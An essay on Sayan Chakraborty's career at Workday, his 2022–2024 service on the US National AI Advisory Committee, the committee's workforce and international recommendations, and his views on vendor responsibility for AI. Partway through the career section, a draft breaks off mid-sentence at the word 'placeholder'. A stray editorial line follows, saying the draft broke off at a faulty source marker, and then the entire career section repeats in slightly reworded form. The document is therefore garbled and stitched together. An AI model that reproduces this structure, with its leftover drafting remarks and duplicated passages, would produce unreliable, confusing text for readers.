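# Sayan Chakraborty: his career, his service on the US National AI Advisory Committee and his views on AI governance

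## His career from spacecraft engineering to Workday and TransUnion

Sayan Chakraborty is an engineer and software executive who led product development and technology at Workday, a US company that sells large organisations online software for managing employees, hiring and finance. He joined Workday in 2015, became one of its two co-presidents in February 2023 and retired in 2025. In April 2022 he joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an unpaid expert panel that advises the US president on AI. He has been a director of TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, since January 2026.

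Workday's business gives its head of technology a direct interest in how governments regulate AI. In the year to January 2024 the company had revenue of $7.3 billion, over 10,000 customers and more than 65 million users under contract, according to its *Definitive proxy* (2024), the statement it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting. Those users are largely its customers' employees. Laws that restrict AI in hiring or promotion can place duties on the employer that uses a tool (the deployer) or on the company that built it (the developer). Workday develops the tools it sells, and either kind of rule affects what it can sell.

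Nearly everything on record about Chakraborty's career comes from companies that employed or appointed him. Their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, are the most reliable sources, because a listed company is legally responsible for what it files. Their biographies and press releases give fewer dates and more praise.

### Spacecraft, satellite navigation and start-ups

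Chakraborty holds a bachelor's and a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Workday lists the subject as aerospace engineering, while TransUnion (2025) lists it as aeronautics and astronautics, the name of the MIT department. Neither company gives a graduation year. He was 55 in May 2023 and 58 in December 2025, so he was born in 1967.

Chakraborty began his career as an engineer on interplanetary spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He also worked on the early commercialisation of GPS, which the US military built. Workday's biography of him as president, *Sayan Chakraborty*, mentions both jobs but doesn't name a mission or his GPS employer. Stuff's introduction to a podcast interview, *Workday's co-president Sayan Chakraborty talks rocket science*, places the GPS work after his time at the laboratory.

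Then came nearly two decades in leadership roles at technology start-ups. TransUnion names Cygnus Solutions, which built software development tools on an open-source model and which Red Hat later bought. A profile on a French market-data site, Zonebourse's *Sayan Chakraborty*, has a longer list:

- Trimble, a maker of positioning products
- Secure Data In Motion, which provided private information sharing
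- SkyeTek, a maker of radio-frequency identification systems, with Chakraborty as chief technology officer and vice president for product development
- Atheros, a maker of wireless chips

Trimble would fit the GPS work. But the profile is a weak source, because it gives no dates for any of these jobs and still lists him as president of a Workday subsidiary in 2026. TransUnion has confirmed Cygnus, but the four names are unconfirmed leads.

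Oracle, the database and business-software maker, was his last employer before he founded his own company. He was vice president of software development there and led teams working on what Workday calls next-generation collaboration products. The Workday and TransUnion biographies don't include the dates he worked at Oracle.

### GridCraft

Chakraborty co-founded GridCraft in June 2013, according to Workday's *Definitive proxy* (2023). He was chief operating officer of the company, which was based in Boulder, Colorado, until Workday bought it. VentureBeat's *Workday Planning gets Worksheets collaborative spreadsheets based on GridCraft acquisition* names Terry Olkin as his co-founder.

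GridCraft made software that let people who could already use a spreadsheet analyse company data. It pulled figures from internal databases, live feeds and outside services such as Salesforce into a single sheet, where users could work on them with ordinary Excel functions and build dashboards that updated automatically. Users could also share a region of a sheet or a single cell, and return to an earlier version. According to a company description from about the start of 2014, preserved by the IT History Society, GridCraft had a dozen pilot customers and planned a test release in March 2014 and a full release that summer.

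TransUnion's 2025 announcement calls GridCraft an "AI/ML analytics company" (ML stands for machine learning, the building of systems that learn patterns from data), but earlier descriptions support only the "analytics" part. The company's own 2014 text describes business intelligence, dashboards and a formula language, and does not mention AI or machine learning. Mergr's *Workday Acquires Gridcraft*, a record of the 2015 deal, describes a cloud-based technology for analysing large data sets through a spreadsheet-like interface, and VentureBeat called the firm a spreadsheet software start-up in 2016. The product may have included some machine learning that these short descriptions left out, but on this evidence "AI/ML" looks like a later addition. This affects how long a record in AI Chakraborty can claim, because the first post in which his biographies put him in charge of machine learning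 is one he took up at Workday in December 2019.

Workday completed the purchase in April 2015 (Enterprise Times, 2016), and Chakraborty joined the following month. GridCraft's technology became Worksheets, the spreadsheet part of Workday Planning, a budgeting and forecasting product that went on general release in 2016. Changes to either the sheet or the planning data updated the other. Chakraborty, by then vice president of software development, told VentureBeat about functions his team had written to go beyond Excel, such as NOTIFYIF, which alerted the user when a value crossed a set threshold. He is more clearly linked personally to Worksheets than to any of the AI products Workday announced later.

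### Six posts at Workday

The dates in this table come from Workday's 2023 proxy statement, and for the last two posts from press releases and share-dealing forms.

| Post | Dates | Documented responsibility | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president, software development | May 2015 to November 2017 | Software development | Aneel Bhusri |
| Senior vice president, technology | November 2017 to December 2019 | Tools and technology | Bhusri |
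| Executive vice president, technology | December 2019 to October 2021 | Core platforms, machine learning, data centres, security | Bhusri; from August 2020 Bhusri and Chano Fernandez |
| Executive vice president, product and technology | October 2021 to February 2023 | The platform and all products | Bhusri and Fernandez; from December 2022 Bhusri and Carl Eschenbach |
| Co-president | February 2023 to late 2024 | The platform and all products | Bhusri and Eschenbach; from February 2024 Eschenbach alone |
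| President, product and technology | Late 2024 to early 2025 | The platform and all products | Eschenbach |

Chakraborty's duties changed most in October 2021, when he became responsible for Workday's products as well as the systems they ran on. An earlier edition of the company biography, Workday's *Sayan Chakraborty*, from his time as executive vice president for technology, lists his responsibilities as the core software, infrastructure and interface platforms, machine learning, data-centre operations, enterprise security, and the teams behind Workday Cloud Platform. In the next edition, he is responsible for the strategy, delivery, infrastructure and security of the platform and of the company's "entire suite of solutions".

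His two later promotions did not change this remit. Workday (2023) announced the co-presidency on 27 February 2023 and wrote that he would continue to lead the product and technology organisation. Workday's Spanish author page from that period, also titled *Sayan Chakraborty*, describes his duties in the same terms as before, as does his biography as president.

Chakraborty and his fellow co-president, Doug Robinson, ranked one level below Workday's chief executives and had separate responsibilities. Chakraborty was responsible for product and technology, while Robinson, co-president since November 2021, had made his career at Workday in sales. Chakraborty became co-president when Robynne Sisco gave up the title to become vice chair. Neither he nor Robinson sat on the board. The co-chief executives were at first Bhusri, who had co-founded Workday in 2005, and Eschenbach, a former president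 of the software company VMware. Eschenbach became sole chief executive on 1 February 2024, a day after Workday (2024) announced the change, and Bhusri stayed on full time as executive chair.

That arrangement makes it hard to say who set Workday's course on AI. In its 2025 proxy statement, Workday described Bhusri, as executive chair, as driving the innovation agenda, "particularly in the pivotal domain of AI and product vision and strategy". The 2024 statement lists Chakraborty among the executive officers and David Somers, the chief product officer, in a tier of management below them. Chakraborty therefore ran the organisation that built and operated the products, while Bhusri, a founder who ranked above him, strongly influenced what they should become.

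The co-presidency ended in late 2024 with a reshuffle on the sales side. On 26 November Workday (2024) named Rob Enslin, a former chief executive of the automation company UiPath, as president and chief commercial officer from 2 December. Robinson retired as co-president, and Chakraborty became president, product and technology, with his existing responsibilities, according to Moomoo's *Workday* (2024), an automated summary of the company's SEC filing. The forms on which executives report dealings in their own company's shares fit this. In April his title was still co-president, as FinancialReports placeholder

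That draft broke off at a faulty source marker, so here is the complete section to use in its place.

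## His career from spacecraft engineering to Workday and TransUnion

Sayan Chakraborty is an engineer and software executive who led product development and technology at Workday, a US company that sells large organisations online software for managing employees, hiring and finance. He joined Workday in 2015, became one of two co-presidents in February 2023 and retired in 2025. In April 2022 he joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an unpaid expert panel that advises the US president on AI. He has been a director of TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, since January 2026.

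Workday's business gives its head of technology a direct interest in how governments regulate AI. In the year to January 2024, Workday had revenue of $7.3 billion, over 10,000 customers and more than 65 million users under contract, according to its *Definitive proxy* (2024), the statement it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting. Those users are mostly its customers' employees. A law restricting AI in hiring or promotion can place the duty on the employer that uses a tool (the deployer) or on the company that built it (the developer). Workday develops the tools it sells, and either kind of rule affects what it can sell.

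Nearly everything on record about Chakraborty's career comes from companies that employed or appointed him. Their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, are the most reliable sources, because a listed company is legally responsible for what it files. Their biographies and press releases contain fewer dates and more praise.

### Spacecraft, satellite navigation and start-ups

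Chakraborty holds a bachelor's and a master's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Workday gives the subject as aerospace engineering, and TransUnion (2025) gives it as aeronautics and astronautics, the name of the MIT department. Neither company gives a graduation year. He was 55 in May 2023 and 58 in December 2025, so he was born in 1967.

He began as an engineer on interplanetary spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He also worked on the early commercialisation of GPS, which the US military built. Workday's biography of him as president, *Sayan Chakraborty*, mentions both jobs but doesn't name a mission or a GPS employer. Stuff's introduction to a podcast interview, *Workday's co-president Sayan Chakraborty talks rocket science*, places the GPS work after the laboratory.

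Then came nearly two decades in leadership roles at technology start-ups. TransUnion names Cygnus Solutions, which built software development tools on an open-source model and which Red Hat later bought. A profile on a French market-data site, Zonebourse's *Sayan Chakraborty*, has a longer list:

- Trimble, a maker of positioning products
- Secure Data In Motion, which provided private information sharing
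- SkyeTek, a maker of radio-frequency identification systems, with Chakraborty as chief technology officer and vice president for product development
- Atheros, a maker of wireless chips

Trimble would fit the GPS work, but the profile is a weak source. It gives no dates for any of these jobs and in 2026 still lists him as president of a Workday subsidiary. The four names still need confirmation, whereas TransUnion has confirmed Cygnus.

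Oracle was his last employer before he founded his own company. He was vice president of software development there and led teams working on what Workday calls next-generation collaboration products. The Workday and TransUnion biographies don't give dates for his time at Oracle.

### GridCraft

Chakraborty co-founded GridCraft, a company based in Boulder, Colorado, and was its chief operating officer until Workday bought it. Workday's *Definitive proxy* (2023) gives the founding date as June 2013. VentureBeat's *Workday Planning gets Worksheets collaborative spreadsheets based on GridCraft acquisition* names Terry Olkin as his co-founder.

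GridCraft made software for analysing company data, aimed at people who could already use a spreadsheet. It pulled figures from internal databases, live feeds and outside services such as Salesforce into a single sheet, where users could work on them with ordinary Excel functions and build dashboards that refreshed automatically. Users could also share a region of a sheet or a single cell, and return to an earlier version. A company description from about the start of 2014, preserved by the IT History Society, mentions a dozen pilot customers, a test release due in March 2014 and a full release due that summer.

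TransUnion's 2025 announcement calls GridCraft an "AI/ML analytics company" (ML is machine learning, in which systems learn patterns from data), but earlier descriptions support only the "analytics" part. The company's own 2014 text describes business intelligence, dashboards and a formula language, and does not mention AI or machine learning. Mergr's *Workday Acquires Gridcraft*, a record of the 2015 deal, describes a cloud-based technology for analysing large data sets through a spreadsheet-like interface, and VentureBeat called the firm a spreadsheet software start-up in 2016. These short descriptions may have left out some machine learning in the product, but "AI/ML" looks like a later addition. This affects how long a record in AI Chakraborty can claim, because the first post in which his biographies put him in charge of machine learning is one he took up at Workday in December 2019.

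Enterprise Times (2016) reported that Workday completed the purchase in April 2015. Chakraborty joined the following month. GridCraft's technology became Worksheets, the spreadsheet part of Workday Planning, a budgeting and forecasting product that became generally available in 2016. Changes to either the sheet or the planning data updated the other. Chakraborty, by then vice president of software development, told VentureBeat about functions his team had written to go beyond Excel, including NOTIFYIF, which alerted the user when a value crossed a set threshold. He is more clearly linked to Worksheets than to any of the AI products Workday announced later.

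### Six posts at Workday

The dates in this table come from Workday's 2023 proxy statement, and for the last two posts from press releases and share-dealing forms.

| Post | Dates | Documented responsibility | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president, software development | May 2015 to November 2017 | Software development | Aneel Bhusri |
| Senior vice president, technology | November 2017 to December 2019 | Tools and technology | Bhusri |
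| Executive vice president, technology | December 2019 to October 2021 | Core platforms, machine learning, data centres, security | Bhusri; from August 2020 Bhusri and Chano Fernandez |
| Executive vice president, product and technology | October 2021 to February 2023 | The platform and all products | Bhusri and Fernandez; from December 2022 Bhusri and Carl Eschenbach |
| Co-president | February 2023 to late 2024 | The platform and all products | Bhusri and Eschenbach; from February 2024 Eschenbach alone |
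| President, product and technology | Late 2024 to early 2025 | The platform and all products | Eschenbach |

His duties changed most in October 2021, when he became responsible for Workday's products as well as the systems they ran on. An earlier edition of the company biography, Workday's *Sayan Chakraborty*, dates from his time as executive vice president for technology and lists his responsibilities as the core software, infrastructure and interface platforms, machine learning, data-centre operations, enterprise security, and the teams behind Workday Cloud Platform. The next edition describes him as responsible for the strategy, delivery, infrastructure and security of the platform and of the company's "entire suite of solutions".

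His two later promotions did not change these responsibilities. Workday (2023) announced his co-presidency on 27 February 2023 and wrote that he would continue to lead the product and technology organisation. Workday's Spanish author page from that period, also titled *Sayan Chakraborty*, and his biography as president both describe his duties in the same terms as before.

Workday's co-presidents divided responsibilities between them and ranked one level below the chief executives. Chakraborty was responsible for product and technology, while Doug Robinson, co-president since November 2021, had made his career at Workday in sales. Chakraborty took the title when Robynne Sisco gave it up to become vice chair, supporting the sales team's work with finance departments. Neither Chakraborty nor Robinson sat on the board of directors. They worked at first under two co-chief executives, Bhusri,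 who had co-founded Workday in 2005, and Eschenbach, a former president of the software company VMware. Eschenbach became sole chief executive on 1 February 2024, as Workday (2024) confirmed the day before, and Bhusri stayed on full time as executive chair.

That arrangement makes it harder to say who set Workday's course on AI. Workday's 2025 proxy statement described Bhusri, the executive chair, as driving the innovation agenda, "particularly in the pivotal domain of AI and product vision and strategy". The 2024 statement lists Chakraborty among the executive officers and David Somers, the chief product officer, in a tier of management below them. Chakraborty therefore ran the organisation that built and operated the products, while Bhusri, a founder who ranked above him, had a strong say in what they should become.

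The co-presidency ended in late 2024. On 26 November Workday (2024) named Rob Enslin, a former chief executive of the automation company UiPath, as president and chief commercial officer from 2 December. According to Moomoo's *Workday* (2024), an automated summary of the company's SEC filing, Robinson retired as co-president, and Chakraborty became president, product and technology, and kept his existing responsibilities. The forms reporting his dealings in Workday shares are consistent with this: his title was still co-president on the April form, copied in FinancialReports' *Workday, Inc. — Director's Dealing 2024* (2024), but had changed by the 3 December form, which appears in FinancialReports' *Workday, Inc. Director's Dealing 2024* (2024).

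He held the new title for about three months. On 25 February 2025 Workday (2025) announced his retirement and named Gerrit Kazmaier as his successor from 10 March. Kazmaier had led data analytics and business intelligence at Google Cloud, and before that had spent nearly 11 years at SAP, a German competitor of Workday. In the announcement, Workday gave no reason for the timing and no last working day for Chakraborty. Kazmaier was still a president of the company in February 2026, when Workday (2026) announced that Bhusri was returning as chief executive to replace Eschenbach.

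### AI products launched under him

Workday's most prominent AI launches of these years came close to his departure. By November 2024 the company was promoting AI features under the brand Workday Illuminate, along with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Constellation Research's *Workday names Enslin chief commercial officer, reports solid Q3* gives a company figure that more than 30% of customer expansions in the latest quarter involved at least one AI product. An expansion is an existing customer buying more, so the figure measures sales, not how much customers used the AI or benefited from it. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought Workday still had to "make its AI strategy tangible" and show what difference it made to customers' employees.

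On the day it announced his retirement, Workday (2025) also listed its recent launches in its quarterly results. These were the Agent System of Record, which lets an organisation manage all its AI agents in one place, and Illuminate agents for payroll, contracts, financial auditing and company policy. These were announcements, and Workday's press releases carry a standard warning that features not yet available may arrive late or never.

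It is hard to establish how much of this was Chakraborty's own work. Bhusri called him "a true AI and ML visionary in enterprise software" in the 2023 release, and both Bhusri and Eschenbach described him as a driving force in the company's innovation strategy. These comments come from announcements of his promotion and retirement, where praise is customary, and neither man pointed to a particular product or decision. The documents show that he led the organisation responsible for building, running and securing Workday's products when the company announced these agents, but not which agents he proposed, designed or held back.

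### The TransUnion board

TransUnion announced on 23 December 2025 that Chakraborty would join its board on 5 January 2026, alongside Charlotte Yarkoni, a former Microsoft executive. TransUnion's core business is consumer credit information, and it also sells services for marketing, fraud detection and risk analysis. Its chief executive, Chris Cartwright, linked both appointments to the company's plans for AI. Chakraborty moved there from Workday, whose software can affect people's jobs, and TransUnion's data can affect their access to credit. As a director, he oversees management but does not run the products.

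TransUnion's board created a new seat for him and classed him as independent, according to the company's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026). His only committee is the Technology Committee, whose chair, Charles Gottdiener, is chief executive of Anaplan. VentureBeat named Anaplan as a competitor of Workday Planning in 2016.

Shareholders elected Chakraborty to TransUnion's board on 12 May 2026 by 179,535,912 votes to 250,336, with 92,152 abstentions, according to the company's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That is 99.9% of the votes cast for or against him. There were twelve nominees for twelve seats, so the result shows a lack of opposition more than a preference for him over anyone else. Shareholders did use the vote to object to another nominee, casting about 12.2 million votes against Russell Fradin, a director since 2018. Chakraborty's term runs until the 2027 annual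 meeting.

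## What the National AI Advisory Committee did and his part in it

Chakraborty served on NAIAC from April 2022 to January 2024. The committee could advise on AI policy but had no power to make it. Most of what it published was collective work, so the clearest evidence of his own part is his membership of two working groups and a short signed statement.

### The law and the appointments

Congress created the committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. The act also set up the National AI Initiative, a federal programme of AI research and coordination, and a White House office to oversee it. Under the U.S. Code's section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, members advise the president and that office on 13 subjects, including US competitiveness, the workforce, cooperation with allies, and accountability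 and legal rights. They report to the president and to committees of both houses of Congress. The section does not require anyone to act on the advice, and it gives members no power to make rules or investigate companies.

The law set a deadline of 1 January 2022 for the first report, but the committee had no members until that April and reported in May 2023. The Commerce Department had called for nominations in September 2021 and received 487 by the October deadline, according to the first-year report, NAIAC (2023). The department chose 27 people and announced them on 14 April 2022. They would serve three-year terms, with a second term possible, and first meet on 4 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the same department, provided administrative support.

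Twelve of the 27 members worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. Another, Victoria Espinel, ran BSA, a trade association for software companies. Seven came from universities, six from non-profit organisations and one, Amanda Ballantyne, from the AFL-CIO union federation. Chakraborty was then Workday's executive vice president for product and technology, but the department selected members as individuals, and that April he wrote that he was joining in a personal capacity.

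### His two working groups

The committee divided its first year's work among five groups, and each member joined two. Chakraborty joined the group on the US workforce, led by Trooper Sanders, head of a non-profit that helps people claim public benefits, and the group on international cooperation, led by Keith Strier of Nvidia. Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, a law professor, were also in both groups. He was not in Espinel's group on trustworthy AI, which studied how to assess and govern AI systems.

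These groups gathered evidence and drafted text for the whole committee to debate. NAIAC presented the result as a consensus, but cautioned that it did not necessarily represent any member's complete opinion. A recommendation on the workforce or foreign policy is therefore not evidence of what Chakraborty wanted, even if his group drafted it.

### The May 2023 recommendations

The first report contained 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. Six of the actions came under the workforce theme and five under international cooperation.

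NAIAC's main proposal for the workforce outside government concerned labour-market data. Federal statistics rely heavily on surveys and describe the national economy well, but they often lack the local, up-to-date detail that a jobseeker or training college needs. NAIAC asked the Department of Labor to prioritise real-time data detailed enough to support conclusions about states, regions and localities, and to seek more money for state computer systems. It also wanted the department to study gig workers and to publish the likely effects of AI on jobs, with advice on which skills to learn. To protect privacy, the department would adopt the Census Bureau's rule that the information may be used only for statistics and that nothing published may identify a person or business.

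The committee based its reasoning on a "skills-based approach" to employment, in which employers give more weight to what people can do than to their formal qualifications. AI could find patterns in skills data and help match workers with jobs. Given Workday's business, Chakraborty had both expertise and a commercial interest in this subject.

The other five workforce actions dealt with the government's own shortage of technical staff:

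- a comprehensive plan for training current and future federal workers
- a Digital Service Academy, with a first class of 500 students who would owe the government five years' work
- AI career paths and training for existing civil servants
- stronger schemes for short-term service, possibly with a reserve corps working up to 38 days a year
- lower immigration barriers for technical specialists

The committee wanted the government to promote NIST's AI Risk Management Framework abroad. The framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. NIST and the State Department would pay for translations, hold workshops at international institutions and give foreign governments technical help. The committee expected this to make national rules more alike and easier for US companies to comply with. That would benefit any company that sells AI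 in several countries, including Workday.

It also proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, an idea that an earlier national security commission had put forward. The institute would have a physical centre in the United States and a network of laboratories and universities in allied countries. The National Science Foundation would lead it, and Congress would provide at least $60 million over five years. The remaining international actions were to deepen alliances, form a coalition on AI and climate, and fully fund the State Department's new technology offices.

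President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 covered much of the same ground. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists the committee's recommendations beside the order's provisions under the heading "Adoptions to Date". Some match closely, such as the committee's request for a senior AI official in each agency, which the order required agencies to appoint. Others match only loosely. For the proposed academy, the report lists only provisions on identifying needs for AI staff and speeding up hiring. The order also credited a different task force with the idea for a national AI research resource. The comparison shows that the White House and the committee often agreed, but not that the committee's advice caused the policy. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

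### His signed statement

Members could add personal statements to the first report, and Chakraborty contributed three paragraphs. He wrote that AI and machine learning could augment human abilities and reduce "low-value effort", but could also have unintended and negative consequences. He called for "balanced frameworks and regulatory approaches" that would build trust and still leave room for innovation, and he wanted policy to keep pace with the technology.

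This is better evidence of his views than any of the 24 actions, but it is very general. He did not mention the NIST framework, endorse a particular recommendation or explain which obligations a balanced law would place on a company like his. Other members were more specific. Christina Montgomery of IBM wrote that her company had advocated risk-based regulation, and Espinel urged the government to encourage private companies to adopt the NIST framework.

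### Risk or rights as the starting point

The sharpest disagreement in the report is in a joint statement by Ballantyne, Pasquale, Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, and Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an AI risk company. They supported many of the recommendations but had wanted the committee to base its work on rights. Their model was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House science office had published in October 2022. The report referred to the Blueprint, but they called that reference "insufficient".

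Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. In a rights-based approach, policymakers first ask whether a use is compatible with people's civil and human rights. For a program that ranks job applicants, a risk-based regulator would ask how often it makes mistakes, whom they hurt, and whether testing and supervision can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. A rights-based regulator would ask whether applicants are treated equally, know that a program is assessing them, and can challenge the result. If any of these conditions isn't met, that regulator would say the employer shouldn't use the program, however much time it saves.

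The NIST framework, on which the committee relied, belongs mainly to the risk tradition. It has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks (govern), works out the setting in which a system will operate and whom it could affect (map), tests the system (measure), and then decides what to do about the risks (manage). It repeats this process throughout the system's life. Users can write a "profile" that adapts the framework to one purpose, such as hiring, which was the committee's example.

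NAIAC wanted at least three federal agencies to try the framework and report back within a year. It also suggested that the White House budget office use purchasing guidance to ensure that government contractors adopted the framework or something similar. That would have made the voluntary framework nearly compulsory for companies that wanted federal business.

There is a good case for starting from risk because it concentrates effort on the uses that could do the most damage. A spelling checker doesn't need the same scrutiny as a tool that rejects job applicants. Starting from risk also gives engineers something to test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued similarly in his own statement that people cannot manage what they cannot measure. The president could begin the agency trials by executive order, without waiting for Congress. Because the European Union was also drafting risk-based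 rules, a common method could help companies and regulators work across borders.

The committee also addressed rights. NIST's definition of trustworthy AI includes privacy and the management of harmful bias, and the committee recommended giving the Justice Department at least $4.45 million more to strengthen its enforcement of civil rights law on algorithmic discrimination.

Haven and her colleagues nevertheless identified a weakness in voluntary frameworks, which is that the organisation that profits from a system can decide how much risk to other people is acceptable. They wanted Congress to pass laws, beginning with data privacy, as well as public-interest audits and ways for people to obtain redress. They also asked for new protections for workers whom algorithms "hired, fired, surveilled, and managed". The committee's report had little on worker protections. The committee noted elsewhere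 that hiring tools can break disability law, but its workforce chapter concentrated on labour data and government recruitment. Chakraborty's membership of the workforce group doesn't explain this, since Ballantyne and Pasquale were members too.

The two sides later moved closer. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive of the committee's work, lists an October 2023 recommendation on implementing the NIST framework "with a Rights-Respecting Approach". At a meeting in February 2024, O'Sullivan argued that the priority given to safety should depend on how risky an AI system was. Risk assessment and legal rights can work together, and the harder disagreement was over whether companies should be legally required to respect the results.

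### Industry members and conflicts of interest

Companies with a seat on such a committee can help to shape advice about their own products. Haven and her co-signatories wanted civil and human rights to take priority over "corporate concerns", and they pointed to the money, data and talent that AI companies had amassed. They did not accuse any member of misconduct. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, objected that the committee had answered none of the more than 20 questions it received from the public for one open meeting.

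The government relied partly on ethics rules to manage conflicts of interest. Members were unpaid "special government employees", a status that brings temporary advisers under federal ethics law. Before appointment they went through a security and conflict-of-interest review, disclosed their finances and certified that they were not registered lobbyists or foreign agents. They could not take part in a federal matter in which they, their spouse or minor children, or an organisation they served as an officer or employee had a financial interest. For Chakraborty, the rule covered Workday's financial interests as well as his own. Members with a conflict could not join the discussion or vote unless an exception applied or officials granted a waiver.

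Some members recused themselves from votes at the meeting of 22 February, according to NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024). Ashley Llorens of Microsoft withdrew from a vote on how federal law enforcement agencies should report their use of common commercial AI products, but members from Google, IBM and Amazon Web Services voted. Ayanna Howard, a university dean, withdrew from a vote on exemptions for sensitive police work. The minutes include no reason for either withdrawal.

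Open meetings, a mixed membership and the lack of binding power were further safeguards. A practical argument for including industry is that people who build AI systems know things about them that outsiders don't. But recusal works best when a decision affects one identifiable company. It is less useful against advice that benefits software vendors as a group, and a record of the final vote would not show a member's influence on an early working-group draft.

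Kathy Pham, who had worked on the committee's staff, later joined Workday. NAIAC had thanked her, among others, in its first report for supporting its work. Her move shows how easily expertise and contacts can pass from a public advisory body to a company whose executive sat on it, though it is not evidence that Chakraborty recruited her or that Workday gained any favour from the committee. The ethics rules in the report covered what members could discuss and vote on, but not where staff went next.

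### His departure and the committee's later work

NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* confirms that the committee planned to reorganise its working groups after the first report. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), on the committee's website, lists the five new groups and their members, but the list dates from after Chakraborty's departure, so it cannot show whether he had joined one.

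The same page gives his service as April 2022 to January 2024, about 15 months short of a full term, and gives no reason for his early departure. Most of the original members stayed until April 2025. The minutes of 22 February 2024 make the end date slightly uncertain, because officials still called his name in four votes and recorded him as "Not present" each time. They may not yet have updated the roll. By May 2024, the year-two report no longer listed him as a member.

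| Date | Committee's work | Chakraborty's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | First-year report | Member |
| October 2023 | Statement on existential risk; recommendation on a rights-respecting use of the NIST framework | Member |
| December 2023 | Recommendation on NIST's AI Safety Institute | Member |
| February 2024 | Votes on AI in law enforcement | Recorded as absent, after the end date on the committee's website |
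| May 2024 | Year-two report; findings and recommendations on AI safety | No longer a member |
| January 2025 | Ten priorities for the Trump administration | No longer a member |

The statement *On AI and Existential Risk* concerned the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In the same month, the committee published findings on *The Potential Future Risks of AI*. Its first-year report had already included existential risks among the topics that government-funded researchers should study. NIST lists the statement and the findings as "non-decisional" documents, separately from the committee's formal recommendations. Chakraborty was a member in October 2023, but that does not show that he agreed with the statement or helped to write it.

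Chakraborty had left the committee a year before it voted on its advice to the new Trump administration. On 28 January 2025 the committee approved a draft report with ten priority areas for AI policy. *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the report's purpose as setting out near-term steps to strengthen US leadership and opening a dialogue with the administration's AI officials. FedScoop (2025), a news site covering government technology, also reported the vote.

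### Whether the committee still operates

NAIAC still exists in law but shows little sign of activity. NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated on 22 July 2026, listed no scheduled meetings and offered the names of current members only on request. NIST was still inviting nominations and said members might have to advise on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

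Federal advisory committees normally end after two years unless the government renews them, as The Fulcrum explains, but Congress exempted NAIAC from that limit. The exemption doesn't oblige the government to hold meetings or keep the seats filled. The Commerce Department added four members in September 2024, and their terms run to September 2027. If the Secretary of Commerce has neither reappointed nor replaced the others since April 2025, the committee has fewer than the nine members it described as its legal minimum.

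The advisory committee's prospects also depend on the Trump administration, which had terminated or suspended more than 100 federal advisory committees by July 2026, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). Congress could revise the committee's role when it reconsiders the 2020 act. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January 2026 hearing, put that reconsideration on the agenda.

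## His case for regulation and for the responsibility of software vendors

Chakraborty's signed statement for NAIAC asked for balanced regulation but named no duties. Speaking as a Workday executive in late 2023, he was more specific, arguing that a company selling AI stays responsible for it after the sale and must build in guardrails and ways to audit it. At the time, Workday was discussing AI laws with several state governments and defending its hiring software against a discrimination suit, and both involved disagreement about where a vendor's responsibility ends.

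### A duty that continues after delivery

His fullest statement is in a sponsored article in CIO, a publication for technology managers, from about the end of 2023. He said technology providers had traditionally considered their job done once they delivered a product, but "that cannot be the approach here". In his view, vendors had to supply "guardrails and auditing capabilities" so that people could see where and how an AI system was being used, adjust it and use it correctly. He also wanted companies adopting AI to ask what its "sharp edges" were and whether a person oversaw it.

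Chakraborty did not set out a full argument for regulation and vendor responsibility, but his description of the technology provides much of one. He explained that a machine-learning system modifies itself in response to data so that it predicts better. Payroll software, by contrast, applies rules that its makers wrote. An AI system's behaviour also depends on its training data and what each customer uses it for, so a fault may appear long after the sale. Usually the vendor can examine the model but the buyer can't. A fault can also reach many employers at once when they share a supplier.

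His public arguments for regulation are less detailed. According to Workday's *Why Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, the company's summary of a video interview with him, AI carries considerable risks without proper regulation, and public policy can help keep its use ethical and transparent. The summary also mentions "clarity and certainty", but as benefits of cooperation between industry and academia. Workday's lobbyists have been plainer than he has in making the common business argument that companies need clear and consistent rules.

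In his post on Workday's blog about joining NAIAC in April 2022, he wrote that academia, industry and government should work together on AI, but he proposed no law there either. He listed six company principles: put people first, care about society, act fairly, respect the law, look after data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. In the sentence saying he joined in a personal capacity, he also praised Workday for "helping to shape an AI policy landscape". The later CIO article mentioned his committee seat when introducing his remarks on government.

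In November 2023 he spoke at Workday Rising EMEA, the company's customer conference in Barcelona. The CFO's *Responsible AI?* quotes him on the need to balance AI's potential with "the responsibility we have towards society". He also said in the article that Workday had "always been engaged with regulators or regulation".

Workday published the post and the video, sponsored the article and ran the conference. Trade reporters chose which of his conference remarks to print, so their coverage is a little more independent of the company, but neither The CFO nor UNLEASH's *AI regulation is like the movie Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2023) mentions the lawsuit Workday was then fighting.

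He also left the important term "auditing capabilities" vague. The capabilities he described would help people understand and tune a product. Workday's critics asked for independent audits, which he did not. In an independent audit, an outsider tests the product and reports the results whether or not the vendor likes them.

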